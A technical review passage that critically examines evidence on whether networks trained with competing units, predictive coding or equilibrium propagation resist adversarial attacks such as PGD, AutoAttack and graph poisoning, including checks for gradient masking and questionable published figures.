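| Width factor | Clean: ReLU | Clean: competing units | PGD, 20 steps: ReLU | PGD, 20 steps: competing units | AutoAttack: competing units | Averaged Auto-PGD, scale-free loss: competing units |
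|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 74.04% | 87.00% | 49.24% | 81.87% | 74.71% | 76.15% |
| 5 | 83.95% | 91.88% | 54.36% | 83.40% | 81.22% | 77.65% |
| 10 | 85.41% | 92.26% | 55.78% | 84.30% | 82.60% | 79.00% |

The gains under PGD are 28 to 33 points, on a harder dataset and with far deeper networks than the Hebbian studies used. Competition therefore looks like a strong alternative to the local rule as an explanation for the robustness.

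The last column is a reason for caution. A randomized network gives a different gradient each time, so a single gradient may not fit the winners drawn at the next evaluation. The averaged attack uses the mean of 20 gradients at each point. At the two larger widths, this attack alone did more damage than AutoAttack's ensemble of four, so randomness had weakened the ensemble. Panousis and colleagues describe the loss as negligible, but more averaging might lower the figures further. Random winners could also have weakened the attacks during training. A network trained on weak adversarial examples loses less clean accuracy, which would fit the unusual rise of 7 to 13 points in the clean columns.

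An earlier paper from the same group, *Local Competition and Stochasticity for Adversarial Robustness in Deep Learning* (2021), measured the distance to the decision boundary for a LeNet-5 on MNIST and found much larger margins with stochastic competing units than with ReLU. But the measurement used a gradient-based search, so randomness could have inflated the margins in the same way.

The winner-takes-all networks differ from SoftHebb in two ways that limit the comparison. SoftHebb's competition is deterministic after training, so random winners cannot explain its resistance to PGD, and SoftHebb was not trained adversarially. The BP network with a softmax is a closer comparison. It has competition but lacks prototype-like weights, and it was not as robust as SoftHebb. Testing a deterministic version of the winner-takes-all networks, trained only on clean images, would show what competition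 contributes by itself.

*Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* attributes the benefit to the computation instead. In sparse coding, neurons in a layer interact through repeated feedback, rather than a single forward pass, until a small set of active neurons can reconstruct the input. The paper argues that most defences change the weights or the training data, but that the form of the computation also shapes the features a network learns. It recommends this kind of recurrent computation as a defence. Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation use a similar iterative process, which makes it less clear what counts as an exact gradient.

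## Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation

Predictive coding and equilibrium propagation both let a network's activity settle before its weights are updated. At test time, a standard predictive-coding classifier becomes an ordinary feed-forward network, so an attacker can treat it like any other. A network trained by equilibrium propagation still settles each time it classifies an image, and an attack has to account for this.

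### How predictive coding trains a network

In a predictive-coding network, a layer's activity $h_l$ need not equal the value that the layer below would compute for it. The layer below only supplies a prediction, and the prediction error $p_l$ is the difference:

$$p_l = h_l - f(a_l), \qquad a_l = W_l h_{l-1}, \qquad F = \tfrac12 \sum_{l=1}^{N} \lVert p_l \rVert^2 .$$

$F$ is the energy, the sum of the squared prediction errors over all $N$ layers. For each training example, the trainer sets $h_0$ to the image and $h_N$ to the label. The weights stay fixed while the hidden activities move downhill on the energy:

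$$\Delta h_l \propto -p_l + W_{l+1}^{\top}\bigl(p_{l+1} \odot f'(a_{l+1})\bigr).$$

The first term pulls a layer towards the value predicted for it, and the second towards a value that would predict the next layer better. Once the activities have settled, each weight matrix takes one step down the same energy:

$$\Delta W_l = \eta\,\bigl(p_l \odot f'(a_l)\bigr)\,h_{l-1}^{\top}.$$

Predictive coding and backpropagation can update weights in different directions, as in a chain of two linear connections with input 1, both weights 1 and label 2. The forward pass gives a hidden activity of 1 and an output of 1, so the output error is 1. In predictive coding, the hidden activity then settles at 1.5 with the label fixed, which splits the error into 0.5 at each layer. Predictive coding changes the first and second weights in the ratio 0.5 to 0.75, while backpropagation changes them in the ratio 1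 to 1, so the update directions are 11° apart. If the label is 1.1, the angle shrinks to 1.4°.

The settling equation contains $W_{l+1}^{\top}$, so the standard form of predictive coding still needs weight transport. Ganjidoost and Orchard (2024), in *Protecting Feed-Forward Networks from Adversarial Attacks Using Predictive Coding*, use a version with separate backward weights that learn by their own local rule. Both sets receive the same update, transposed, so the difference between them stays constant during training and matters less as the weights grow.

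### At test time, settling gives the forward pass

At test time nobody knows the label, so the network settles with only its input fixed, as Millidge, Salvatori and colleagues (2022), in *Predictive Coding*, describe. The result follows from the energy. The top layer has no layer above it, so it stops moving only when $p_N = 0$. In the layer below, the second term of the settling equation then disappears, which leaves $p_{N-1} = 0$. The same step repeats down to layer 1. At the only point where the activities can rest, every prediction error is zero and

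$$h_l = f(W_l h_{l-1}) \quad \text{for every layer,}$$

which is the ordinary forward pass.

The trained classifier therefore computes the same function as a feed-forward network with the same weights, and has the same exact input gradient. An attacker can skip the settling and run standard PGD. In practice, the settling often changes nothing. Rosenbaum (2021), in *On the relationship between predictive coding and backpropagation*, starts the activities at their forward-pass values, where the energy is already zero if the output is not clamped.

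The argument does not cover generative versions, in which the label layer predicts the image. These networks have to search for the label that best explains the image, and their settled state is not the result of a simple forward pass.

### When the updates equal those of backpropagation

Predictive coding produces an ordinary network, so it can affect robustness only through the weights it finds. Some versions find exactly the weights that backpropagation would.

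| Version of predictive coding | Weight updates compared with backpropagation | Difference in robustness to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Slopes and predictions held at their forward-pass values while the errors settle | identical | none |
| Z-IL, in which each layer updates when the error first reaches it | identical | none |
| Activities that stay close to the forward pass | approximately equal | little |
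| Full settling, with nothing held fixed | different | possible |

If the predictions are held fixed, the errors settle to the error signals of backpropagation. Rosenbaum points out that this makes predictive coding algorithmically equivalent to backpropagation, and he questions whether the modified version is any more biologically plausible. Z-IL starts from the forward pass, where only the output layer has an error. The error moves down one layer with each settling step, and a layer that updates when the error arrives receives the backpropagation signal.

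Rosenbaum shows that when predictive coding settles fully, its updates equal those of backpropagation only where the gradient is zero. He trained a five-layer convolutional network on MNIST with each method and got similar accuracies, although the updates differed. After more than 100 small settling steps, the predictive coding updates in the last two layers were close to the true gradient, but those in the first two still differed substantially. The same predictive coding method failed on a six-layer network for CIFAR-10, where the loss kept growing.

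Most networks trained on harder datasets have stayed near the backpropagation end of the table. *Predictive Coding Approximates Backprop along Arbitrary Computation Graphs* (2020) reports almost the same accuracy for convolutional networks trained on colour images with predictive coding and with backpropagation. The predictive coding updates stayed close to the true gradient throughout training, but took roughly 100 times as much computation as backpropagation. It would be surprising if such a network were more robust, since almost the same updates from the same starting point should lead to almost the same function.

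### What the stability bounds cover

Full settling is the case in which a real difference could arise, and it has a theory. Mali, Salvatori and Ororbia (2024), in *Tight Stability, Convergence, and Robustness Bounds for Predictive Coding Networks*, divide the energy into the output loss $L$ and the residual energy $\tilde E$ of the hidden layers. They treat training as a system that moves downhill on the sum. If someone disturbs the trained weights $W^*$ by a small $\Delta W$ and training continues, their robustness theorem gives

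$$\lVert W(t) - W^* \rVert \le C e^{-\lambda t}\,\lVert \Delta W\rVert + O(\epsilon),$$

where $C$ and $\lambda$ are positive constants and $\epsilon$ is the size of the disturbance, not a limit on pixel changes.

This bound concerns recovery from changes to the weights. It has no term for a change to the image and gives no lower limit on the adversarial distance. The exponential term also overstates the recovery, because the last term is of the same order as the disturbance and does not shrink with time. As stated, the bound guarantees only that the weights stay near $W^*$. The proofs also assume smooth activation functions, which excludes ReLU, and an energy that reaches its minimum where both $L$ and $\tilde E$ do.

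Mali and colleagues nevertheless conclude that predictive coding handles changes to the input better than backpropagation, and attribute this to the residual energy. In a feed-forward classifier, the residual energy cannot help at test time because, with the output free, it settles to zero for every image, altered or not. Any benefit would have to come from the trained weights, and the theorems do not describe how sensitive the resulting function is to input changes.

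Their experiments measured accuracy and training speed and included no attacks. On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network (VGG-5) reached 88.16% accuracy with backpropagation and 88.02% with the cross-entropy version of predictive coding, averaged over 15 random seeds. On CIFAR-100, the figures were 60.86% and 61.94%. These networks would suit a direct robustness test because their clean accuracies nearly match, which avoids the confound in most comparisons with FA. PGD or AutoAttack would run on them unchanged.

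### Predictive coding on graphs

Some direct attacks on models trained with predictive coding use graph data. In *Robust Graph Representation Learning via Predictive Coding*, Byiringiro, Salvatori and Lukasiewicz (2022) classified the nodes of a graph, such as the papers in a citation network, from each node's features and those of its neighbours. They trained a standard graph convolutional network (GCN) with backpropagation and a version with the same structure, GPCN, with predictive coding. The two had similar clean accuracy on three citation datasets, for example 80.72% and 80.7% on CORA.

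The attacker here adds or removes links, or changes features, instead of shifting pixels. For attacks on trained models, Byiringiro and colleagues used Nettack, which designs its changes on a surrogate model trained on the same data. They allowed from one to five changes per target node and scored each model by

$$\sum_{q=1}^{5} q\,p_q ,$$

where $p_q$ is the accuracy after $q$ changes. The maximum is 15. On CORA, GPCN scored 3.26 and a GCN 2.05. On PubMed, the largest of the three datasets, the scores were 4.21 and 1.14. Dividing by 15 gives a weighted average accuracy of 28% against 8% on PubMed, so GPCN lost far less but was still wrong most of the time.

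Byiringiro and colleagues took the GCN scores for this test from an earlier study by other researchers, so the victim nodes and training details may differ. They found the same ordering in other tests, for which they trained their own GCNs and used 40 victim nodes. With 30 altered features per node, the GCN misclassified around 70% of the victims and GPCN fewer than 30%. All of these results are also limited by the use of a surrogate-based attack, which favours whichever target resembles the surrogate less. GPCN minimizes the same kind of energy, so with its outputs free it should settle to the forward pass of a GCN. An attacker could therefore copy its weights into a GCN and compute an exact attack.

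Poisoning attacks corrupt a model's training data. They do not involve adversarial examples, but they test the training rule more directly, because it is applied to the corrupted data. Byiringiro and colleagues used Mettack to alter up to 25% of the links, and also tested a second architecture, the graph attention network (GAT). The table gives accuracy at the 25% rate.

| Dataset | GCN, backpropagation | GCN, predictive coding | GAT, backpropagation | GAT, predictive coding |
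|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 44.16% | 54.27% | 54.78% | 49.68% |
| CiteSeer | 57.49% | 58.43% | 61.85% | 62.02% |
| PubMed | 73.34% | 75.69% | 65.41% | 68.94% |

Predictive coding improved the GCN on all three datasets, though the ten-point gain on CORA had a standard deviation of 7.25 points. For the GAT, backpropagation did better on CORA at every poisoning rate, including on clean data, while predictive coding did better throughout on PubMed. If the rule itself protected models, the benefit should not depend so much on the architecture and the dataset.

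### Predictive coding added to an existing classifier

Ganjidoost and Orchard use predictive coding to clean images before passing them to an ordinary classifier, which was trained by backpropagation and stays unchanged. A separate predictive-coding network (PCnet) receives the attacked image and settles. It then settles again with the input released, which lets the image itself move towards the network's prediction.

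The MNIST experiment used only adversarial examples that fooled the classifier. After PCnet adjusted them, a fully connected classifier labelled 81% correctly and a convolutional one 84%. The main reported improvements, about 82% on MNIST and 65% on CIFAR-10, apply only to images that PCnet itself had classified correctly before the attack. These made up 74.22% of the MNIST test images and 22.59% of those in CIFAR-10, so the CIFAR-10 result describes less than a quarter of the dataset.

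The attacks, FGSM, BIM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner (C&W), used only the classifier's gradient and did not account for PCnet, which a white-box attacker would know about. BPDA suits this defence well because PCnet changes an image only slightly, so the identity is a good substitute for it. Ganjidoost and Orchard report a perturbation size of 0.75 for their main MNIST and CIFAR-10 results. On a 0-to-1 pixel scale, that is enough to erase any image, so either the scale is different or the attacks fell far short of the limit.

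One part of the experiment does test a classifier trained by predictive coding, by having PCnet itself label the same adversarial examples. It correctly labelled 70% of those made against the fully connected network and 68% of those made against the convolutional one. It had classified all the original images correctly, so attacks designed for other networks lowered its accuracy by about 30 points. This is evidence that it is vulnerable to transferred attacks, though PCnet is a weak classifier trained on only 6,000 digits.

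*Predify* (2021) adds predictive-coding dynamics to networks already trained with backpropagation, so its results concern recurrent processing at test time. Feedback connections let the network revise its activity over several time steps, and targeted attacks succeeded less often as the steps went on. *Predify* acknowledges that robustness was still far below that of state-of-the-art defences. Later critics have argued that the attacks covered too few time steps to be an adequate test.

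### The two phases of equilibrium propagation

Equilibrium propagation needs a network whose state $s$, the activity of all its neurons, settles to a minimum of an energy $E(s;\theta,x)$. Connections run in both directions between neighbouring layers and have the same weight each way. Montanari, Bullo and colleagues (2026), in *Energy-Based Dynamical Models for Neurocomputation, Learning, and Optimization*, set out the mathematics. The first settling, or free phase, ends in a state $s^{0}$. For the second, or nudged phase, a small multiple $\beta$ of the loss joins the energy, and the network moves to a new state $s^{\beta}$. The gradient of the loss at the settled output is then

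$$\nabla_\theta L = \lim_{\beta \to 0} \frac{1}{\beta}\Bigl(\nabla_\theta E(s^{\beta}) - \nabla_\theta E(s^{0})\Bigr).$$

For a network with pairwise connections this becomes a rule that each synapse could apply by itself:

$$\Delta W_{ij} = \frac{\eta}{\beta}\bigl(s_i^{\beta}s_j^{\beta} - s_i^{0}s_j^{0}\bigr).$$

Suppose two connected neurons settle at 0.80 and 0.50, and the nudge with $\beta = 0.1$ moves them to 0.82 and 0.51. Their product rises from 0.4000 to 0.4182, and dividing this increase by $\beta$ gives a weight increase of 0.182 times the learning rate.

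A finite nudge makes the gradient estimate slightly wrong. A third phase with the opposite nudge, $-\beta$, removes most of the error because the leading error terms of the two nudged phases cancel. As the nudge approaches zero, the rule becomes equivalent to recurrent backpropagation, an older method for training networks that settle. The robustness question differs from the one about FA because equilibrium propagation computes nearly the true gradient, which leaves little scope for its weights to differ from those found by backpropagation in the same network. Its networks differ from the usual image classifier in that they settle to an equilibrium.

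### The exact gradient of a network that settles

Let the settled state satisfy $s^* = G(s^*, x)$, where $G$ is one step of the settling process, and let $J$ be the matrix of derivatives of $G$ with respect to $s$. A change in the image affects the state directly, and then again through the feedback connections, round after round. Adding up the rounds gives the exact input gradient:

$$\nabla_x L = \left(\frac{\partial G}{\partial x}\right)^{\!\top} \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \bigl(J^{\top}\bigr)^k\, \nabla_s L .$$

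Attack software usually differentiates through a finite number $T$ of settling steps, which cuts the sum off after about $T$ terms. If each round contributes 90% as much as the one before, ten steps miss about 35% of the total and 70 steps miss less than 0.1%. Too few steps can make a network look robust for the same reason that a wrong feedback matrix can. If signals move up one layer per step, a four-layer network gives no gradient at all with fewer than four steps, because the image has not yet affected the top layer.

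In equilibrium propagation, the image is held fixed while the network settles, so any perturbation to it is present at every step and shifts the stable state by the amount given by the formula above. The usual argument for the robustness of such networks is that they return to the same stable state after a small disturbance, but this is true of memory networks that receive the image only as their starting state.

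### Equilibrium propagation under attack

Mansingh, Kucer and colleagues (2024), in *How Robust Are Energy-Based Models Trained with Equilibrium Propagation?*, describe their study as the first of its kind. Their EP-CNN has four convolutional layers that settle together, and a fully connected layer that reads out the answer. They trained it on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 with the three-phase rule, using 250 free settling steps and 30 nudged ones, and compared it with three kinds of baseline:

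- BP-CNN, a feed-forward network with four convolutional layers, trained by backpropagation with batch normalization.
- The same feed-forward network after adversarial training on PGD examples of various strengths.
- A vision transformer (ViT), an architecture that processes an image as a sequence of patches.

They averaged the results over five random seeds. They ran two white-box attacks on the full test sets, PGD with 20 steps of size $\varepsilon/8$ and C&W. They also ran AutoAttack, and Square on 600 images per dataset. Some attacks used the L-infinity limit and others an L2 limit, which caps the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. The last two columns of the table show networks adversarially trained at L2 limits of 0.5 and 1.0.

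| Dataset and attack | BP-CNN | ViT | EP-CNN | Trained at 0.5 | Trained at 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, clean | 88% | 85% | 88% | 82% | 74% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 0.31 | 31% | 48% | 63% | 79% | 76% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 1.00 | 11% | 19% | 15% | 35% | 52% |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | 20% | 25% | 63% (doubtful) | 72% | 72% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 5% | 7% | 15% (doubtful) | 21% | 36% |
| Square, 8/255 | 13% | 15% | 47% | 50% | 55% |
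| CIFAR-100, clean | 67% | 59% | 64% | 62% | 56% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 0.31 | 21% | 23% | 37% | 52% | 52% |
| PGD, L2, ε = 1.00 | 10% | 9% | 11% | 22% | 31% |
| AutoAttack, 3/255 | 15% | 15% | 27% | 51% | 51% |
| AutoAttack, 8/255 | 7% | 7% | 6% | 17% | 26% |
| Square, 8/255 | 12% | 11% | 24% | 32% | 38% |

The EP-CNN was clearly more robust than the BP-CNN at small perturbations, with equal or nearly equal clean accuracy. Based on interpolation between the published PGD points, it kept the same accuracy under perturbations roughly 1.5 to 2.5 times as large. The advantage disappeared at larger perturbation limits. At 8/255, the most common limit for CIFAR images, the EP-CNN had 6% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under AutoAttack, compared with 7% for the BP-CNN. Adversarial training gave much higher accuracy than the EP-CNN under PGD and AutoAttack, but it lowered clean accuracy.

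The two doubtful entries probably come from a copying error. For the EP-CNN on CIFAR-10, the published accuracies under AutoAttack at four L-infinity limits are 86%, 63%, 44% and 15%, the same as those under PGD at four L2 limits, although the limits are not equivalent. A perturbation of 5/255 in every pixel value has an L2 length of about 1.09, so accuracy at an L-infinity limit of 5/255 should be close to accuracy at an L2 limit of 1.0. For the other four networks, accuracy at 5/255 is lower or at most five points higher, but for the EP-CNN it is 29 points higher. The CIFAR-100 figures do not have this problem and are more reliable.

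Other entries in the table also call for caution. Both adversarially trained networks score higher under weak attacks than on clean images, 79% against 74% in one case, which should not happen on the same images. The undefended BP-CNN keeps 5% to 7% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, where the BP-trained ResNet-56 of Hamzaoui and Baghdadi fell to 0.0% under Auto-PGD alone. The attacks may have been slightly below full strength for every network.

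The C&W results are hard to interpret without the perturbation sizes, because the attack doesn't limit them. It minimizes a combination of perturbation size and misclassification loss, balanced by a constant $c$. At $c = 0.01$ on CIFAR-10, the EP-CNN kept 24% accuracy, the ViT 45%, and the network adversarially trained at 1.0 kept 5%. On CIFAR-100, the EP-CNN had the highest accuracy, 45%. A network may have scored higher because it resisted the attack or because the attack made larger changes to the other networks' inputs.

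### Did the attack differentiate through enough steps?

Mansingh and colleagues checked for gradient masking by generating PGD examples while differentiating through 10 to 70 free settling steps. The attack grew stronger with more steps, and the curves for 60 and 70 steps overlapped within their error bars, as the truncated sum predicts for an attack that converges to the exact gradient. An attack with only ten steps would have made the EP-CNN look more robust than it is.

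The results with Square, a gradient-free attack, agree. AutoAttack reduced the EP-CNN's accuracy on CIFAR-100 more than Square did at every perturbation limit, for example to 10% against 36% at 5/255, so the gradients were informative. The order is reversed for an FA network attacked through its feedback weights. Under Square, the EP-CNN also kept 34 points more accuracy than the BP-CNN on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. With 600 images, the margin of error for each figure is at most about four points, too small to explain the gap.

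Two further results are consistent with a real but limited advantage. On images with common corruptions such as noise and blur, the EP-CNN beat all the baselines on CIFAR-10 except when the corruption changed the contrast, while the adversarially trained networks did poorly. Adversarial perturbations against the EP-CNN also looked more like meaningful changes to the object, as they did for the SoftHebb networks. However, 20 PGD steps is a fairly small number. A longer attack with restarts and 70 or more settling steps would show whether the advantage at small perturbation limits holds.

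### The learning rule or the recurrent architecture

The EP-CNN and the BP-CNN differ in more than their training. The EP-CNN settles to an equilibrium using feedback between layers, while the BP-CNN makes a single forward pass. The BP-CNN also uses batch normalization, which may affect robustness by itself. The comparison therefore does not show that equilibrium propagation caused the EP-CNN's advantage.

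Mansingh and colleagues did not include a control that trains the same settling network by backpropagation through time, which runs the settling steps forward and then sends the error back through all of them. Equilibrium propagation approximates the same gradient, closely in its three-phase form, so the theory suggests that the two networks should reach similar weights and similar robustness. If they did, the benefit would come from the architecture, and any training method could obtain it. A difference would have to come from the finite nudge or from incomplete settling.

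A simple linear case shows one way in which feedback could matter. Take two layers with $s_1 = W_1 x + W_2^{\top}s_2$ and $s_2 = W_2 s_1$. Solving for the settled top layer gives

$$s_2 = W_2\,\bigl(I - W_2^{\top}W_2\bigr)^{-1} W_1 x .$$

Feedback raises the strength of a pattern transmitted through $W_2$ from $\sigma$ to $\sigma/(1-\sigma^2)$, provided $\sigma$ is below 1. For two patterns with strengths of 0.9 and 0.3, the ratio between them grows from 3 to about 14. Feedback makes the network more sensitive to both patterns and does not dampen perturbations, but it makes the strongest patterns dominate the output. This could improve robustness if those patterns reflect the object and the attacker mostly exploits weak ones. This argument comes from a toy network, and no experiment has tied it to the EP-CNN's results.

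Settling to a fixed point does not seem to be enough for robustness. Deep equilibrium models also classify from a fixed point, but they learn by backpropagation and usually find the fixed point with a general-purpose solver. Mansingh and colleagues note that these models are not robust on their own and that researchers usually combine them with adversarial training. They add that earlier attacks on such models often used approximate gradients, so the reported robustness may be overestimated. These models lack the symmetric feedback between layers that an energy function requires. An architectural explanation of the EP-CNN's robustness would therefore have to rest on that feedback, and comparison with the control network trained by backpropagation through time would test that explanation.
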